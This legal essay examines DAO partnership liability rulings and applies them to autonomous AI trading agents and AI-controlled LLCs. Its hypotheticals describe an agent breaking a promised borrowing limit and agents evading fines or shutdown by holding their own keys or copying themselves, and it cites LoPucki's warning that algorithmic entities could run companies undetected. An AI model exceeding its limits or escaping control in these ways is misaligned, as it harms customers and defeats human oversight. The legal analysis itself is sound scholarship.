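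Three lawyers at Perkins Coie wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* (September 2025) that only California's federal courts had dealt with whether a DAO can be sued, and that none had reached a full decision on the merits. No court had ruled on the question in a case where the DAO itself appeared. Congress had passed a major cryptocurrency law, the GENIUS Act, that July, but it concerns stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar) and did not change who owes a DAO's debts.

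### The case against treating holders as partners

Miles Jennings, a senior lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, warned after the *Lido* ruling that even posting in a DAO's forum could make someone liable for what other members did. His firm was a defendant, and his warning goes further than the ruling. Each of the three investors that remained defendants had spent millions of dollars or bought a tenth of the tokens, and had also taken some part in governance. Still, Jennings had reason to worry about how little participation was enough, because apart from its purchase, the case against his firm rested largely on an announcement of what it planned to do and one opinion. A commentator interviewed by DL News was calmer, noting that the decision only let the case proceed and did not bind other courts.

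Carla Reyes and Hurt (2025), in *The Contractarian Joint Venture*, make a more basic objection. Partners can ruin one another, so partnership law has traditionally let people choose their partners. Token holders are often strangers who trade under pseudonyms. Chhabria's implied agreement may satisfy the statute, but it gives a holder no way to find out who the other partners are or whether they can pay their share.

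The two law professors imagine an art student who paints one section of a public mural after other artists vote to include it. Years later somebody sues over a different section, and a court holds the student liable as a partner in the whole mural. This is a good argument for protecting a volunteer who writes a little free software, but it is less persuasive for bZx, which had customers, paid staff and a treasury that its token holders controlled.

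Reyes and Hurt also explain why DAOs keep facing the partnership question. DAO organisers want to avoid securities law, and one way to make a token look less like a security is to give its holders a real say in the business. But having more say also makes the holders look more like partners.

Their proposed reform includes adding a presumption that a DAO is not a partnership to the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, the model for California's statute. The presumption's effect would depend on what a claimant had to prove to overcome it. If proof of active control were enough, Paradigm might still be a partner but a small BZRX holder would not be, which is roughly the result Samuels's theory would produce. If the presumption were harder to overcome, customers could be left with only a claim against a treasury they had no means of seizing.

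The best reason for the rulings is that somebody has to bear the loss when a DAO is careless. Without partners, the loss falls on the customers, who usually have the least control over the software. Large token holders can insist on better security or on registration, but the argument is much weaker for small holders, who can do little except sell.

### What registration changes

Goldman thought the solution was to set up the DAO as a legal entity that protects its investors. In California this works because an association formed under another business statute, such as an LLC law, is not a partnership, and its members get the protection of that statute.

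Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as LLCs since 2021. If bZx DAO had registered, the customers could still have sued it and anyone who was personally careless, but a small holder would normally have risked only the value of their tokens.

In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups of at least 100 members. Membership alone does not make anyone liable for a DUNA's debts. A DUNA can run a business and pay people reasonably for their work, but it must use its profits for its nonprofit purpose and cannot pay dividends. It therefore suits a group that wants to maintain software better than one whose members want income from its fees. To organize as a DUNA, BZRX holders would have had to give up the power to share out the treasury, a power Burns cited as part of the evidence that they were co-owners.

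Bloomberg Government noted that a registered entity can also hire lawyers and answer a lawsuit. Doing so might have prevented the default judgment against Ooki DAO. But the entity has to be the one running the business. Lido's founders had registered companies to operate a website, and Dolphin argued that this counted against a partnership. Chhabria rejected the argument because, according to the complaint, those companies' legal documents disclaimed control over the DAO.

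## Do the rulings reach AI agents and organisations run by AI?

Companies that sell blockchain services have begun to cite the Ooki and *Sarcuni* rulings in articles about AI agents that make trades or payments without a person approving each one. BlockEden.xyz's *When AI Agents Own Assets* makes the broadest claim, that if the partnership theory holds, anyone who casts a token vote on an agent, changes one of its settings or even gives it a prompt could become a defendant. Chainscore Labs thinks that people who fund and govern a harmful AI agent would be easier to hold liable than the token holders in the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against LBRY. But in that case the regulator accused LBRY, a company, of selling unregistered securities, and did not seek any money from LBRY's token holders.

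Legal scholars seem to have written little that applies either ruling to AI agents, so the claim that the rulings reach them rests mainly on trade commentary, some of which misstates the cases. BlockEden.xyz writes that the Ooki judgment also held the founders personally liable, but the judgment was against the DAO alone, and the founders had settled separately. An article by the law firm Harris Sliwoski, *The DAO of Joint Liability*, treats the *Lido* ruling as having made individual token holders liable for the DAO's debts, but that ruling only let claims against three large investors go forward. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Greater risks facing DAOs and their tokenholders from recent court rulings* is more careful about *Sarcuni*, describing the holders as people "sufficiently alleged" to be partners.

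Suppose that 200 customers deposit $2 million with an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency, and its website promises that it will never take positions worth more than twice its deposits. The agent builds a $20 million position, the market falls by 7.5%, and it loses $1.5 million of the customers' money. Whom they can sue depends on who was behind the agent.

### One company runs the agent

If one company built and ran the agent, the customers can sue that company for breaking its promise about borrowing, or for negligence. They do not need to prove that a partnership or an association existed.

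The company might blame the AI. An airline tried this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case and adds that a defendant can be liable if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if exactly how it happened was not. The company therefore could not escape liability by showing that nobody had predicted this particular trade, since heavy losses are the usual result of too much borrowing.

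Calling the software an "agent" gives the customers only limited help. An employer's liability for an employee's wrongs normally depends on the employee having committed one, but software has no legal duties to break. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents under common law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that if a founder staffed a start-up with AI agents and left them unsupervised, it would be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable for what they did. The customers therefore need to show that the company itself did something wrong, such as giving the agent no fixed borrowing limit.

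Product liability is another possibility. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). But this law developed around physical products, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes, and it mostly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, not for financial losses such as a lost trading balance. The research institute LawAI has published a proposal for negligence claims over autonomous agents, but it also concerns personal injury.

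*Sarcuni* is more useful here on duty than on partnership. Judge Burns's reasons for letting the bZx customers sue over purely financial losses do not depend on the service being a DAO. His refusal to enforce terms of use hidden at the bottom of a web page could also matter, though Frankfurt Kurnit raises a harder case, in which a customer's own AI agent accepts the terms and it is unclear whether the customer had notice of them.

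### Token holders run it together

Now suppose that 1,000 people hold the trading agent's governance token, vote on its strategy and share its profits. These facts are close to those in *bZx*. On Burns's approach, anyone who held the token that night could owe the customers the full $1.5 million, whereas the theory in *Lido* would limit that liability to holders able to take a meaningful part in the business.

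The holders would reply that the AI chose the trade. Judge Orrick rejected a similar argument in the Ooki case because the holders controlled the software. If the holders here could have lowered the borrowing limit, paused the agent or replaced the model, using AI changes little, because the bZx software also traded and sold collateral without anyone's approval.

Some token votes give holders much less control than this. Modulus Labs and Giza are exploring DAO structures for AI networks, but their governance covers technical settings and not the AI models themselves, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). BZRX holders, by contrast, could also hire staff and spend a treasury.

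BlockEden.xyz's list of possible defendants is too long. Partners are co-owners of a business, and a customer who prompts the agent to trade more cautiously doesn't own any of the business. An engineer who tunes the model for a fee doesn't either, even if the fee is a share of profits, because California's partnership statute doesn't treat people as partners for receiving profits as wages or payment for services. BlockEden.xyz also suggests that whoever supplied the agent's market data is "increasingly" a partner, but neither ruling supports this.

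Even if the holders were genuine partners, the customers would have to prove negligence. In *Sarcuni*, the plaintiffs could point to a precaution that bZx had taken on one blockchain but not on two others. A losing trade alone would not prove negligence, since careful traders lose money too. The customers would have a stronger case if the holders had voted against paying for a safety test, or had never installed a circuit breaker, which Allen and colleagues describe as a program that suspends an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal.

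The holders would also be unwise to ignore the lawsuit. Bloomberg Government notes that some DAOs never contested whether they could be sued, because they wrongly assumed courts would see them as mere smart contracts.

### AI agents hold the votes

An AI agent can hold governance tokens and vote with them if it controls the keys to a wallet. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes an experimental project, Ailve DAO, whose AI can control the results of votes and pay out funds automatically.

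The members of an association must be persons, and nobody in the Ooki case disputed that the token holders were. Somebody would dispute it if the voters were AI agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* observes that legal systems do not currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. A court would therefore probably look first for the person behind each wallet. If an investment fund uses an AI agent to vote its tokens, the fund is still the holder.

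The difficult case is an agent that bought its tokens with its own earnings and keeps them in a wallet no person can open. Suppose such agents hold 90% of the trading service's tokens and two people hold 5% each. Two people are enough for a partnership. Under Burns's approach, each of them could owe the whole $1.5 million, although the AI agents could outvote them on everything. Under the *Lido* theory, neither person has much capacity to take part, so there may be no partners. A court that disliked both results might try to hold whoever set up the agents liable, but it would need to use ordinary negligence law.

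If AI agents hold every token, the DAO doesn't meet the definition of an association, because that definition requires people. *Suing a DAO* (2025) explains that one can see a DAO either as an actor in its own right or as technology that carries out the acts of others. Orrick rejected the technology view because people were using the software, but here no people are using it, at least as token holders.

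*Decentralized Autonomous Organization and AI Legal Personhood* (Brown, Dahdal and colleagues, 2025) argues that the state laws letting a DAO register as an LLC may be a step towards legal personhood for AI. The weakness in this argument is that those laws make the registered company a legal person, and running a company does not give its manager, human or AI, the company's legal personhood.

### Nobody owns the agent

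In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way for software to get most of the benefits of personhood under existing law. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) sets out the steps. A person forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program specifies, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property, make contracts and be sued, but the program makes its decisions. A corporation would not work, because its directors must be human, and a partnership with no partners probably cannot continue.

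The plan depends on the company surviving without members. Under the model LLC statute, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without any. Fagan thinks the operating agreement may be able to override this rule, because the statute does not include it among the grounds for dissolution that an agreement cannot change. New York's version allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets. Even so, Fagan regards survival beyond the grace period as uncertain.

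Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes LoPucki's summary that "anyone can confer legal personhood on an autonomous computer algorithm" by putting it in control of an LLC. LoPucki called the results algorithmic entities and warned that they would be most successful in crime. States compete to register companies and seldom know who controls them, so an algorithm could control a company undetected and move it to another state if the rules tightened.

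Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not let a gap in the LLC statutes give software a status no legislature meant to grant. This is a good answer to Bayern's memberless company but a weaker one to LoPucki, because an AI could avoid the problem by paying someone to remain a member and sign whatever it sends.

The trading customers would find it easier to serve legal papers on a memberless LLC than on Ooki DAO, because a registered company must name someone to receive them. But the LLC would have no partners to pay its debts. Fagan suggests that courts could hold the creator liable under existing rules, such as those for disregarding a company's separate status, if the customers can trace the creator.

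If they cannot, Fagan would usually give ownership to the first party to gain access to the AI and take custody of it, and the government would offer a bounty if nobody wanted it. His main concern is untaxed income. The idea works less well for an agent that owes $1.5 million, because few people would claim it if they also had to take on its debt.

The agent might also operate without a company and trade through smart contracts that nobody can alter. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its developers had permanently given up the power to change some of its smart contracts. The court held that those unchangeable contracts were not property that the Treasury could block under the sanctions statute, because nobody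 could own them or stop others from using them. The bZx contracts were different because whoever had the keys could rewrite them.

*Van Loon* did not protect the people involved with the software. Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands brought criminal cases against Tornado Cash developers. Allen and colleagues explain that the dispute was over maintaining the service, not writing the unchangeable code. They think it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue if an AI agent maintains a service and no human directs it.

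### Notice, fines and shutdown without an owner

A customer could paste a summons into the trading agent's chat box, as the CFTC did with Ooki DAO's. Even if the agent wrote a competent reply, that would show only that the software had received the text, not that any person had seen it. People involved in Ooki DAO, by contrast, had discussed the papers.

Scholars disagree about whether a fine would have any effect. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) thinks nobody can meaningfully fine an AI agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) answer that almost any goal takes money and computing power, so a capable agent has reason to avoid losing them. Their argument holds only if someone can collect the fine. A court officer cannot take funds from a wallet if only the agent has the keys, although the issuers of the largest dollar-pegged tokens can freeze those tokens at any address.

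Closing the website would work only until the agent built another one. The agent's computing power is a better target, because a large AI model normally needs servers that somebody rents out. A court could try to extend an injunction to cloud companies, as Orrick did to web hosts.

This would fail against an agent that can copy itself elsewhere. Allen and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI models could copy themselves on one machine but could not yet spread to outside servers unaided, partly because they struggled with identity checks. That limit may not last. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic's October 2026 research, *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*.

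### Other ways to make someone pay

Several proposals would settle who pays before an agent starts trading. One would require every agent to have a registered human or company sponsor. Arbel and colleagues propose a detailed version, the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and named humans own. A public registry would list the owners and the company's digital keys. The AI in charge could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100, and anyone dealing with them could check those permissions in the registry. Whatever an AI did with the company's credentials would count as the company's act.

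The main objection is that people who want to avoid responsibility will not register, or will name a shell company as sponsor. Arbel and colleagues agree that voluntary registration would not be enough and expect that the law may eventually have to make registration mandatory. The technical groundwork is also incomplete. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents were final.

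A registered owner might not owe much either. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so if the trading agent's A-corp held $100,000, the customers would normally lose the other $1.4 million unless the owner was personally at fault or had abused the company. They argue that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the loss deters nobody. That may be true, but the customers also want compensation, and the owner would have kept the profits if the trade had gone well.

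Compulsory insurance would give them a better chance of being repaid. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) proposes a system called ETHOS, in which reviewers would settle disputes using a blockchain record of the agent's decisions, and smart contracts could then enforce compensation. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), ETHOS also includes a global registry of agents and special legal entities that must carry insurance. Insurers would have difficulty if many agents failed at once. Allen and colleagues point out that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, so one market shock could produce thousands of claims on the same night.

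Posting collateral avoids the need for an insurer, but covering the full $1.5 million loss would have tied up money equal to three quarters of the customers' deposits. Xu suggests that agents without assets could stake their reputations instead. A damaged reputation may discourage future customers, but it does not repay those who have already lost money.

Under strict liability, whoever deployed the agent would pay even if they had been careful. The customers would not have to prove negligence, the hardest part of a *Sarcuni* claim. Blycha and colleagues warn that without insurance and reliable records of who is responsible for each agent, the possible losses would discourage people from using agents. Existing strict liability laws may not cover the example. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, covers software and compensates for injury,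 damaged property and lost data, but purely financial loss is not enough to bring a claim. BlockEden.xyz nevertheless says that the directive would treat an agent that loses customers' funds like a defective car.

Legal personhood would let the customers sue the AI itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that full personhood could shield people from liability, because they could deliberately shift responsibility for harm to the AI. If the trading agent had $100,000 in its wallet, customers who won a $1.5 million judgment against it could collect at most $100,000, and its creator could start another agent the next day. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" in 2017. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, BlockEden.xyz reports, and the EU left it out of later drafts.
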